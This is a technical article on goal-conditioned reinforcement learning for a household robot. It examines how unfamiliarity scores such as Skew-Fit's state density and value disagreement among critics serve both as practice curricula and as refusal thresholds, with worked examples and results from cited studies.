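# Unfamiliar goals as practice targets and as grounds for refusal in goal-conditioned agents

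## Why an unfamiliar goal can invite practice or refusal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a single agent learns to bring about many outcomes and takes the desired outcome as an input each time. The example throughout is a household robot that puts things in their places. Someone might ask it to put a mug on the kitchen table, a bowl in the top drawer or a wine glass on the high shelf, and each of these placements is a goal.

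Nobody can train such a robot on every placement, so it will eventually face an out-of-support goal, one unlike any in its training data. Some researchers treat unfamiliar goals as the best ones to practise, because the robot still has something to learn from them. Others treat them as grounds for refusal (declining to pursue the goal) or another form of abstention, such as asking for help or handing over to a cautious fallback policy. The two groups often measure unfamiliarity with the same quantity. This causes a good deal of trouble if the robot keeps learning after people start using it, but little otherwise.

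### How an agent learns to reach goals

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), receives the current state s and a goal g and picks an action a. For the robot, s holds the positions of its arm and the objects, a is a small movement of the gripper, and g is a target position for the object, with some tolerance. The usual reward is sparse: as Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem, the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and 0 when it gets there. A value function estimates the total reward to come:

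Q(s, a, g) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98, a placement that takes ten steps has a value of about −9, and one that the robot never manages has a value of −50. The value function therefore doubles as a rough map of what the robot can do.

With a sparse reward, the designer doesn't have to write a formula for partial progress, but an untrained agent gets almost no information to learn from. A robot that never gets the mug onto the shelf receives the same string of −1s whatever it tries. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem using the replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which the algorithm draws its training samples. After each attempt, the transitions are stored a second time with the original goal replaced by one the agent achieved.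 If the robot aimed for the shelf but left the mug on the counter, it can then learn from the attempt as a successful example of putting the mug on the counter. This substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them.

In a toy problem where the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target string, the standard algorithm handled strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it handled 50. Relabelling also let a simulated arm learn to push, slide, and pick and place objects, and the resulting policies worked on a physical robot. Relabelling remains a prominent way to deal with sparse rewards, and *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) lists several methods that apply it to fixed datasets.

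Relabelling lets the robot learn more from an attempt it has already made. The curriculum, the changing distribution from which the robot draws its practice goals, determines what it attempts.

### Rarity and value disagreement

Rarity is how seldom a goal, or states like it, occurs in the agent's experience. If p(g) is the estimated probability density of g in that experience, a natural score is

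u(g) = −log p(g).

*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) builds a curriculum on this idea by giving rarely visited states extra weight as practice goals. Where densities are hard to estimate, random network distillation can be used instead. It trains one network to match the outputs of a fixed random network on inputs the agent has encountered. The trained network's error tends to be large on inputs the agent has not encountered.

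Value disagreement is the spread of the return that several separately trained value functions predict for one goal:

u(g) = standard deviation of Q₁(g), …, Q_K(g).

Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, sample practice goals according to this spread. In the example above, the value functions all estimate roughly −9 for a placement the robot has mastered and roughly −50 for a hopeless one. Their estimates differ for a frontier goal, which the robot reaches on some attempts and misses on others. They reason that another attempt at such a goal provides the most information.

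Both scores are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, rather than randomness in the environment. In an example from *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), the number a die will show is random, but uncertainty about whether the die is loaded is epistemic, because enough rolls will settle it. An agent can get stuck if its score mixes the two. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the standard case, in which an agent that seeks out prediction errors stays in front of a television showing noise because the errors there never shrink.

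In principle, disagreement among value functions is a better measure when outcomes are random. Suppose a wooden ball stays on a certain shelf half the time and rolls off the other half, whatever the robot does. With enough data, every value function will predict the average return, about −30, so the disagreement will vanish even though the outcome is still random. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) explicitly separates the uncertainty that learning can reduce from the uncertainty it cannot, using value functions that predict a whole distribution of returns. It measures the first by the disagreement between these functions and the second by the variance of their averaged distribution.

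### The conflict

Let u(g) be either score. A curriculum samples practice goals with probability

C(g) = f(u(g)) / Z,

where f is an increasing function and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A refusal rule declines g whenever u(g) > τ, where τ is the refusal threshold. If the robot applies the refusal rule to its practice goals as well, the curriculum becomes

C_τ(g) ∝ f(u(g)) if u(g) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

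Because f is increasing, the goals that the threshold rule removes from the curriculum are the ones that had the highest practice probabilities.

An invented example shows how much practice on unfamiliar goals a refusal rule can remove. Let f(u) = u, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments, and let the scores be 1 for the mug on the table, 3 for the bowl in the drawer, 8 for a plate in the drying rack and 12 for the wine glass on the high shelf. Without a refusal rule, the robot spends half of its practice on the glass and a third on the plate. Setting τ = 6 excludes both goals, which made up five-sixths of the original practice. The robot now spends three-quarters of its time on the bowl and the rest on the mug, which it can already place. Because it no longer attempts the glass, it collects no new data about it, so the glass's score stays above the threshold unless practice on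 similar goals lowers it.

How much learning is lost through refusal depends on how well u(g) tracks what the robot would learn. If a goal is rare because it is impossible, refusing it loses no learning. But the loss can also be larger than the scores indicate, because skills depend on each other. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three skills, each of which starts with a 10% chance of success and gains ten percentage points per practice round. One skill alone earns a reward of 1, and the other two in sequence earn 4. A robot that always practises whatever helps most immediately never practises the pair, though twenty rounds are enough to master both. A refusal rule that blocked one skill of the pair would make practising the other pointless too.

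Dropping the rule during practice restores the curriculum. The robot then spends five-sixths of its practice on goals where its behaviour is, by its designers' threshold, too untested to offer to a user.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) treat a closely related conflict as a difference in sign. Exploring agents commonly add a bonus for unfamiliar actions to the reward, while an agent that learns from a fixed dataset should subtract it. Every action in the dataset is familiar and has a bonus near zero, so subtracting it from the recorded rewards would have almost no effect. The researchers instead subtract it from the value estimates of the actions that might come next. The sign differs, they explain, because an exploring agent corrects its own mistakes. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, sees the real return and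 lowers the estimate. An agent confined to a dataset can't try the action, so the error stays and spreads to other estimates.

The same double use appears elsewhere. Random network distillation began as an exploration bonus, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses it as part of a failure alarm. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that epistemic uncertainty is used both to drive exploration and to decide when an agent needs guidance.

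### Who sets the goal, and where the practice happens

Self-correction through trial assumes that failed attempts do little harm, which is true in simulation. If a robot drops a simulated wine glass, the simulation only has to be reset, so the robot has no reason to refuse any goal. Engineers can let it practise on whichever goals score highest for unfamiliarity, stop training, choose a refusal threshold for the finished policy and only then put the robot in a kitchen. Jeong and Bajcsy (2024) follow this order in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, training the network that screens users' requests before deployment and querying it only afterwards. The conflict between practice and refusal is mild here because the two never overlap in time, but it remains because a goal that was familiar in simulation may look quite different in a real kitchen.

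Learning after deployment removes that separation, and roboticists have good reasons to want it. Vats and colleagues argue that pretraining cannot cover everything a robot will meet, and propose that it practise during downtime. Given 30 practice episodes, their physical robot arm learned to work a toaster. Given 60, it instead learned to open and close a microwave, because hot oatmeal earned a higher reward. *RoboRSI* (2026) describes a system that turns repeated runs of tasks such as household cleanup into a growing library of skills.

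*Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) divides a deployed robot's day into task time, when a person has given it a goal, and free time, when it chooses its own. The distinction matters for refusal because turning down a requested goal inconveniences the person who asked, although that person can rephrase the request, accept a substitute or do the job by hand. Nobody is inconvenienced at the time when the robot turns down a goal it set itself, and there may well be nobody in the room, but the robot later lacks a skill. People also mostly ask for routine things, whereas a practice curriculum deliberately selects goals that score high for unfamiliarity, so a refusal threshold that rarely affects requests may block most of the practice.

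Kumar and colleagues limit the danger by keeping the skills fixed and letting the robot adjust only their parameters, such as where to grip an object. They also assume that the robot can never get permanently stuck, which is a reasonable assumption for toys and a bin but a poor one for glassware. Practice in the world also involves more than the goal itself. Their robot sometimes had to execute 19 skills in a row to collect one data point on sweeping.

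Practice also complicates the threshold. Römer and colleagues set theirs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores from a small set of successful runs to choose a threshold with a bound on the rate of false alarms. The bound applies to runs of the policy that produced those scores, so once practice changes the policy, the bound is no longer guaranteed until someone recalibrates. The practice runs also add to the data behind u(g). If the score is updated with that data, the robot may accept a request that it refused earlier, even though τ has not changed. That is welcome if the robot has learned to place the glass, but the score alone does not establish that it has.

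### Unlearned, likely to fail, or harmful

A high u(g) could mean that the robot has not learned the goal, that it would fail if it tried, or that pursuing the goal would do harm. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The scores are imperfect even as evidence about learning. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs from its internal features. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because the features that separate cats from vehicles do not separate cats from dogs. They argue that ensembles do not solve this problem. The experiment used classifiers, not value functions, but the same concern applies. Value functions trained on mugs may give similar values for a wine glass because they all treat it as a mug.

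A robot may also succeed at an unfamiliar task, such as placing a bowl of a new colour. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of actions is also highly uncertain. A familiar task that always fails is a worse problem for a refusal rule. In one of Kumar and colleagues' environments, a ball always rolls off a slanted table. After enough attempts, the robot's value functions would converge on −50, their disagreement would fall below any sensible threshold, and a rule based only on disagreement would accept a request that is certain to fail. Rarity would stay high if it counts placements achieved. A refusal rule based on disagreement therefore also needs the predicted value.

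The two scores are even less able to detect harm. The robot should decline to place a knife on the low table when a toddler is playing there, even if it has never missed in hundreds of earlier placements. The reward records only whether the knife reached its target, so neither score accounts for the toddler. Jeong and Bajcsy address this with a set of failure states, which someone must specify separately from the target. Their robot accepts a goal only if it expects to reach the target without entering a failure state.

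Failure is acceptable during practice, and even necessary, because a frontier goal is by definition one that the robot sometimes misses. A sock that lands beside the laundry basket provides useful data. But the sock and the wine glass may have the same u(g), so a rule for unsupervised practice needs another source of information about breakage.

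## How Skew-Fit turns rarely visited states into practice goals

Pong and colleagues designed Skew-Fit for robots that practise without supervision and later receive goals from a user. It chooses practice goals by rarity alone, without estimating how difficult a goal is or what the robot might break on the way. This makes it a fairly clean case for studying what happens to a refusal rule that uses the same density.

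### Varied goals, reliably reached

A goal in Skew-Fit is a complete state. For a robot with a camera, that means an image: to request the mug on the shelf, someone supplies a picture of the mug on the shelf. The objective is to maximise the mutual information between the goal G and the state S in which the attempt ends:

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S).

H stands for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. H(G) is high when the practice goals are varied. H(G | S) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing where the mug ended up. If the robot always reaches the commanded goal, the final state reveals the goal and H(G | S) is zero. If the robot leaves the mug on the table whatever the command, the final state reveals nothing about the goal, so the two terms are equal and the objective is zero.

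The same quantity also equals H(S) − H(S | G), which explains why Pong and colleagues don't just reward the robot for visiting many states. A robot that scatters mugs all over the kitchen has a high H(S), but it can't put a mug in a particular place when asked.

Ordinary goal-conditioned training already reduces H(G | S) because it rewards the robot for reaching the goal. Raising H(G) is harder. Entropy is highest when the goals are uniform over all valid states, but the robot has no list of those states, and random pixels almost never form a picture of a kitchen. The only images certain to be valid are the ones the robot has already recorded, and most of those show outcomes that are easy to reach.

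### The algorithm

Skew-Fit uses a generative model q to produce new goals and to estimate the density of a given state. In the image experiments, q is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Each round t has four steps.

1. The agent draws goals from q_t, tries to reach them and records the states it visits.
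2. It gives each recorded state s the weight w(s) = q_t(s)^α, where α is negative, so that states with a low density get a large weight.
3. It resamples the recorded states, picking each with probability w(s) / Z, where Z is the sum of the weights.
4. It fits the next model, q_{t+1}, to the resampled states by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model until those states are as probable as possible.

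The exponent α controls how strongly the algorithm favours rare states. At α = 0 all the weights are equal, so reweighting leaves the distribution of states unchanged. At α = −1 each weight is one over the density, so with an exact density model a single round would make the resampled states uniform. The model is never exact, and values between −1 and 0 make progress slower but less dependent on its errors. Early in training those errors are so large that Pong and colleagues leave the reweighting off for at least the first 5,000 steps.

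The Skew-Fit paper tests the reweighting by itself on images of a door collected by a robot moving at random, most of which show the door closed. It compares VAEs on a balanced set of door images, using a score on which lower is better. A VAE trained on balanced data scored 20,175.4, one trained normally on the unbalanced images scored 20,178.0, and one trained on the unbalanced images with Skew-Fit scored 20,175.9. Reweighting therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between normal training on unbalanced images and training on balanced data.

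### When the goals become uniform

Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the goal distribution converges to the uniform distribution over valid states. Suppose every round raises the distribution's entropy unless the distribution is already uniform. Entropy cannot exceed that of the uniform distribution, so it must approach a limit. If each round also acts continuously, so that distributions with similar entropies still have similar entropies afterwards, that limit must be the maximum.

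Whether a round raises the entropy depends on the density model. With an exact model, it does for any α from −1 up to but not including 0. With an approximate model, the log of the estimated density must have a positive covariance with the log of the true density, which roughly means that the model tends to rate frequently visited states as more likely. Some range of α just below zero then raises the entropy, but the proof doesn't establish how wide that range is, and it may differ from round to round.

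The other conditions are stricter than they look. The proof assumes unlimited samples in each round and a policy whose final states are at least as varied as its goals. It also assumes that the agent has some chance of reaching every state. Occasional random actions ensure this if the agent can get from any state to any other, but it can't do that in environments where things can break permanently.

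### Simulated arms and a real door

In the simplest of the 2020 experiments, an agent with a near-perfect policy started in one of four connected rooms. When it drew its goals uniformly from past experience, it mostly kept setting goals near its starting point, but with Skew-Fit it came to cover all four rooms. In a labyrinth with a simulated four-legged robot, Skew-Fit was the only method to make significant progress, against competitors that included hindsight relabelling, a generator of goals of suitable difficulty and a bonus for novel states. The labyrinth runs used α = −2.5, well outside the range that the exact-density proof covers.

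In three further tasks, a simulated robot arm had to open a door, push a puck or lift an object using only 48 × 48 pixel images. Pong and colleagues built on RIG, an earlier method that draws practice goals from a VAE without reweighting. They tested each policy on goals spread evenly over the valid states and measured how far from the target it finished. Skew-Fit consistently finished closer than RIG and the other methods. On the pushing task, it halved the final distance compared with α = 0. The other methods usually failed because their goals narrowed to a few familiar outcomes, such as a closed door or a puck in its starting position. In the lifting task, the other methods' rate of pickups hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps. The Skew-Fit robot saw the object in the air a few times, began to set that as a goal and picked the object up more and more often.

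For the physical experiment, the researchers trained two agents to open a door with a real arm, one using RIG and the other RIG with Skew-Fit. Neither received a task reward or human guidance. Every seven and a half minutes, the researchers tested the agents on five goals and judged by eye whether the door had reached the right angle. The RIG agent began to open the door only after five hours. The Skew-Fit agent opened it occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. The researchers summarise the Skew-Fit result as learning from pixels in about five hours, with a final success rate of 95%.

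Neither agent could do much damage, because the arm's hand stayed inside a ten-centimetre cube and the door opened to at most 45 degrees. The experiment is good evidence that practising on rare states works on a physical robot, but little evidence of what such a robot would do around breakable objects.

### What followed Skew-Fit

Later work has made the reweighting more stable. *GRIMGEP* (2020) combined Skew-Fit with a measure of learning progress, which allowed α = −0.75 without destabilizing training. In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) attribute the instability to Skew-Fit calculating each image's weight individually from the VAE's output, so that a small change in the VAE can change the weights abruptly. Their method, DRAG, produces the weights with a second network that learns slowly and gives similar images similar weights. On four mazes and a task in which a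 robot arm starts hemmed in by walls, Skew-Fit often, but not reliably, escaped the small region where RIG got stuck. DRAG succeeded on significantly more of the test goals.

Other work questions whether goals should be chosen by rarity at all. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2023) compares its method, SVGG, with MEGA, a relative of Skew-Fit that practises whichever achieved goals have the lowest density. MEGA discovered all the valid goals, but its success rate levelled off in almost every environment because it had no way to return to goals it had reached but not mastered. SVGG instead trains a network to predict success and favours goals the agent has an intermediate chance of reaching. When the researchers added walls partway through training, SVGG recovered its earlier performance, but MEGA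 didn't.

This result also matters for refusal. A robot that judges familiarity by the density of its past visits will keep treating a shelf as familiar after a new cupboard door has blocked it, because the record of those visits hasn't changed.

Salt and Gallagher (2025), in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, nearly build a refusal rule into the curriculum. They estimate the density of the states likely to follow from the current state and action, and let the agent practise only on goals between a lower and an upper quantile of that density. This excludes the least likely goals, as C_τ does. But quantiles are relative, so some goals always remain, and in the adaptive version each success moves the band towards less likely goals. The experiments are small. On a simulated motor, both this method and uniform sampling succeeded on 90% of test goals, but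 only the new method did so in all three of its best runs.

### How practice wears away a refusal threshold

An invented example shows how Skew-Fit affects a refusal rule that uses its density. Suppose the household robot practises putting a tea towel in three places, and has put it on the rail in 60% of its attempts, in the drawer in 30% and on the hob in 10%. Assume also that the density model is exact, the policy reaches every goal, and α is −0.5, the value Pong and colleagues used for the real door. The refusal rule declines any goal with a density below 0.2, which corresponds to τ = 1.61 for the score u(g) = −log p(g). At first, the robot would therefore decline a request to put the towel on the hob.

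The weights in the first round are 0.6^−0.5 = 1.29 for the rail, 1.83 for the drawer and 3.16 for the hob. Multiplying each weight by the place's share of the visits gives 0.775, 0.548 and 0.316. These add up to 1.639, so the hob's new share is 0.316 / 1.639 = 0.193. The next round starts from the new shares.

| | Rail | Drawer | Hob | Does the rule refuse the hob? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | Yes |
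| After round 1 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | Yes |
| After round 2 | 0.403 | 0.339 | 0.258 | No |
| After round 3 | 0.368 | 0.338 | 0.294 | No |

After two rounds, the robot accepts the request only because it has visited the requested state more often. The entropy of the goals has risen from 1.30 to 1.56 bits, out of a possible 1.58, which is progress by Skew-Fit's objective. But the robot has learned nothing about whether a towel on the hob is dangerous, because the hob was cold every time it practised and every placement counted as a success. It hasn't become more skilful either, since in this example it could reach the hob from the start.

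The details of the rule affect how quickly this happens. If the rule uses the average density over all rounds so far, including the starting data, the hob's density stays below the threshold for one more round and then reaches 0.211. If the robot also applies the rule to its practice goals, as in C_τ, the hob's density in new data falls to zero and the refusal lasts.

Engineers could instead freeze a copy of the density model at deployment and use it for refusals. The hob would then stay at 0.1 no matter how much the robot practised. But every harmless place that was rare before deployment would stay there too, and the robot would keep declining requests for things it had since learned to do well. Someone would have to review and approve those places one by one, using information the density doesn't contain.

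### Unvisited states and a flat density

Even without this erosion, there are two problems with using Skew-Fit's density to refuse goals.

Skew-Fit resamples only states that the robot has visited, using each state's estimated density to decide how often to practise it. An error in the density of an unvisited state therefore has no effect on the weights. Such an error can matter if the robot draws goals directly from the VAE, as it did in the pushing task, but in the other image tasks and on the real door the goals came from the resampled states. A refusal rule, however, is most useful for requests unlike any recorded state, where no data has corrected the density estimate.

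Practice and refusal also require different behavior from the model at very low densities. A density near zero would give a single state an enormous weight, so Pong and colleagues choose a model whose estimates can't collapse to zero. That is sensible for practice, but for refusal, a near-zero estimate should distinguish a strange request from a merely uncommon one.

The second problem comes from the convergence result. Once Skew-Fit has converged, the density is uniform over the valid states and no longer ranks them. In the tea-towel example, all three places end with a probability of one third, so no threshold would let the agent accept the rail and refuse the hob. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent would accept all three places. If there were ten places, each would end with a probability of one tenth, and the agent would refuse them all at the same threshold.

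A flat density could still separate valid states from everything else if the model gave low values outside the valid set. SVGG uses a separate model for this, a one-class support vector machine, which is a classifier that draws a boundary around the states the agent has reached. SVGG keeps practice goals inside that boundary. The boundary grows as the agent explores, so it too would come to include the hob. SVGG uses it only to judge whether a goal is reachable, and it is a reasonable guide to that.

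### Density models on unfamiliar images

The old proposal to refuse low-density inputs depends on density models giving low values to unfamiliar things. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a generative model that calculates densities exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood it gave to pictures of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 photographs, even though they were unlike its training images. The house numbers scored 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, where a lower score means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

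They found the same reversal with VAEs, the type of model that Skew-Fit uses, and with several other pairs of datasets. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

A short identity explains why. Let P be the familiar data, Q the unfamiliar data and q the model. Then

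E_P[log q] − E_Q[log q] = KL(Q‖q) − KL(P‖q) + H(Q) − H(P),

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the two kinds of data and KL measures the mismatch between a distribution and the model. A refusal rule needs the left side to be positive. Good training makes KL(P‖q) small, which helps. But if the unfamiliar images are much simpler, H(Q) − H(P) is a large negative number and can outweigh the rest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from this identity. They also cite work showing that the reversal can occur when the density model is perfect, so better training alone won't remove it.

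For the household robot, the risky case would be a plain image, such as an empty white surface in a room it has never entered. If most of its training images show a cluttered kitchen, the unfamiliar surface might well get a higher density than the kitchen images. The experiments above compare image collections that have little to do with robots, so it is unclear how often this would happen in a home.

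Most remedies add a second piece of information to the likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) checks whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data rather than just high. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence turns up only about once in 38,000 tries, so seeing it would be good reason to suspect a different coin. The typicality test caught several of the cases that plain likelihood had missed. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds a second threshold, on the number of directions in which an image can vary locally, and clearly outperforms likelihood alone.

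The problem was still open in 2026. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still treats likelihood as an unreliable detector and instead tests the random noise from which the model would have generated an input. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for reducing everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers. Its method judges inputs in batches, which doesn't suit a robot that must answer one request at a time. Li and colleagues conclude that generative models, like classifiers, have fundamental limits as detectors.

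Kim and Yoon propose a remedy that needs no further training of the density model. They use a separate network that already recognises a wide range of pictures to extract features from the training images, and store these in a memory bank. They then add noise to each new image, adding more the less it resembles its closest match in the bank, and measure the likelihood of the result. The noise makes unfamiliar images more complex, which lowers their likelihood. With plain likelihood, Glow-type models trained on CIFAR-10 score below 0.1 at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar, where 0.5 is chance. Adding noise corrected the ordering on all ten pairs of datasets they tried.

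The method worked about as well when the density model received only the noise, without the image. In that version, all the information about what the picture shows comes from the comparison with the memory bank, and the density model only converts the amount of noise into a score. A robot that keeps learning while it uses this method would need a rule for which images enter the bank. If practice images are added, a picture of the towel on the hob will soon have a near-perfect match, so it will receive almost no noise and pass the check.

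## How value disagreement finds goals at the edge of ability

Value disagreement comes closer to measuring what the robot can do than Skew-Fit's density, which measures where the robot has been, because it uses predictions of how well an attempt would go. If a cupboard door blocks a familiar shelf, the value functions that make these predictions begin to change once attempts fail. Zhang and colleagues used the predictions to build a curriculum called value disagreement sampling (VDS), which is good at finding goals that the robot can almost reach. A refusal rule based on the same score would turn down those goals and could accept impossible ones.

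### From value functions to practice goals

VDS trains K value functions, usually called critics, alongside the policy. Each episode has five steps.

1. VDS draws N candidate goals uniformly from the goal space. For the household robot, this might be every position inside a box around the kitchen.
2. Each critic predicts the return that the current policy would earn on each candidate.
3. For each candidate g, VDS calculates δ(g), the standard deviation of the K predictions.
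4. It picks one candidate with probability f(δ(g)) / Σ f(δ(gₙ)), where the sum runs over all N candidates and f is an increasing function.
5. The policy attempts the chosen goal, and the policy and all the critics train on the recorded transitions.

The critics start from different random weights and train on different random batches of the agent's experience. Zhang and colleagues used three critics in their main experiments and set f(δ) = δ. The policy's training algorithm receives goals from VDS but never uses the critics, so engineers can add VDS to almost any goal-conditioned method.

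The critics disagree most about goals at the edge of the agent's ability. The agent takes some random actions to explore, so it sometimes reaches such a goal by luck. Zhang and colleagues argue that these occasional successes make the critics' predictions vary.

### Three critics and three goals

This affects both practice and refusal. Suppose, for example, that three critics each predict the household robot's chance of success at putting a mug on the table, putting a wine glass on the high shelf, and standing a bottle upright in a drawer too shallow for it. The refusal threshold is 0.1.

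| Goal | Predicted success | δ(g) | Share of practice | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the table (easy) | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.008 | 3% | No |
| Glass on the high shelf (frontier) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.245 | 94% | Yes |
| Bottle in the shallow drawer (impossible) | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.008 | 3% | No |

The critics in VDS predict returns rather than success probabilities, but this doesn't affect the practice shares. With the values used earlier, about −9 for a success and −50 for a failure, a success probability p corresponds to a return of −50 + 41p. Every deviation is 41 times larger, so the shares stay the same and the threshold of 0.1 becomes 4.1.

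This works very well as a curriculum because the robot spends almost all its practice on the glass, the one goal where practice could help. It is close to useless as a refusal rule, because the robot would accept the bottle goal, which it can never achieve, as confidently as the mug goal, which it has mastered. If the robot also applied the refusal rule to its practice goals, it would drop the glass and divide its time equally between the mug and the bottle.

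Practice can bring the critics' deviation for the glass below the threshold in two ways. The robot might become good at placing the glass, so that the critics predict 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. Or it might stop improving at a success rate of one half, so that they predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The deviation is 0.008 in both cases, so the rule would accept both requests, even though the robot would drop half the glasses in the second case.

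A rule that also uses the predicted value handles this example correctly. It could compute a pessimistic estimate, such as the mean prediction minus two standard deviations, and accept only goals that score at least 0.9. The mug scores 0.94, the glass 0.01 and the bottle about 0.004, so the robot would accept only the mug. The rule relies on the critics being right when they agree.

### Eighteen simulated tasks

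Zhang and colleagues tested VDS on 18 simulated tasks with sparse rewards. Four used a robot arm that had to reach, push, slide or pick up objects. Nine used a robotic hand with 24 joints, which mostly had to turn a block, an egg or a pen to a target orientation. The other five were navigation tasks, three in mazes with a simple point agent and two with a four-legged robot.

On the arm, hand and maze tasks, the researchers compared VDS with uniform goal sampling and with three curricula based on learning progress, the rate at which the agent's results are changing. All the methods used hindsight relabelling unless stated otherwise. VDS learned from fewer attempts than the others on most of the 16 tasks, although uniform sampling was competitive on some. On the four-legged robot, they compared VDS with GoalGAN, which trains a network to generate goals of intermediate difficulty. VDS learned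 faster, even though the comparison favoured GoalGAN in two ways. The GoalGAN agent received credit for touching the goal at any point in an episode, while the VDS agent had to be there at the end, and the researchers did not count the steps GoalGAN used to label goals as easy or hard.

The maze maps are the most direct evidence that disagreement is highest at the edge of the robot's ability. At the start of training, the critics' random weights make the goal distribution nearly uniform. As the robot learns to reach places near its starting corner, disagreement concentrates along the boundary between those places and the rest of the maze. The practice goals move outward with this boundary.

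A refusal rule would be hard to apply in the first of these stages. All goals have similar scores then, so no threshold separates the ones the robot can reach from the ones it can't, and a threshold chosen then would mean something different later. The maps also leave out the third maze, where walls close off the centre completely. That maze would have been a useful test of whether the critics agree about impossible goals.

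Zhang and colleagues also found that ten critics did no better than three on the maze tasks, and concluded that VDS doesn't need extremely accurate estimates of uncertainty. Replacing f(δ) = δ with an exponential, a square or a hyperbolic tangent made little difference either. This is surprising because, in the example above, squaring the deviations would raise the glass's share of practice from 94% to 99.8%, while the exponential would lower it to 39%. All these functions rank the goals in the same order, which seems to be enough for a curriculum.

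VDS improved learning without hindsight relabelling too, but the combination worked best.

### Goals that the training data never covered

In the maze maps, disagreement is highest at the frontier and lower beyond it. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern in agents trained on fixed datasets and tested on goals outside the region the data covered. Its method, GOAT, trains five critics and gives extra weight to training examples on which they disagree. GOAT uses disagreement as a proxy for rarity because density is hard to estimate when states and goals have many dimensions.

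To check the substitution, they trained GOAT to move a point around a plane and calculated the critics' disagreement for a grid of goals. Disagreement was low near goals achieved in the data and higher elsewhere, so a threshold would refuse goals far from the data, which is much closer to what a refusal rule needs. *DISCOVER* (2025), a later curriculum with six critics, relies on the same assumption that critics converge only on what appears often in their training data.

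The difference may come from whether the training data includes failed attempts at distant goals, though neither study tests this. VDS draws candidates from the whole goal space, so early in training the robot often attempts goals far beyond its ability. About a fifth of the transitions in each training batch keep their original goal, so the critics train on many of those failures and can learn to agree on a low value. In most of GOAT's tasks, by contrast, the researchers relabelled every transition with a goal that the same trajectory later reached. They also kept only trajectories whose achieved goals lay inside the training region. The critics therefore had no examples of failed attempts at distant goals. They had to extrapolate, and networks with different starting weights extrapolate differently.

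If this is right, learning after deployment could change one shape into the other. Suppose the household robot leaves the factory with critics trained only on relabelled successes. They predict 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 for the bottle in the shallow drawer, so the deviation is 0.29 and the robot refuses. The robot then practises with the bottle at night and fails every time, after which the critics predict 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. The deviation falls to 0.008, and the robot accepts the request the next morning. The refusal rule has become worse because the critics have correctly learned that the robot fails at this task.

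Yang and colleagues continued training some agents after the offline stage. These agents had learned to handle objects on the right side of a table, and now practised on both sides. The agent trained with GOAT learned faster than the others. The experiment compared learning speeds, so it doesn't show what happened to the critics' disagreement during practice.

A robot that refused every unfamiliar goal would turn down many that it could achieve. In the same study, GOAT succeeded on 90.3% of attempts when the test conditions matched the data and on 67.9% when they didn't. In one pushing task, it moved objects from the right side of the table to the left 69.3% of the time, although the data contained only movements within the right side. Whether a failure rate of about one in three is acceptable depends on how easily the object breaks.

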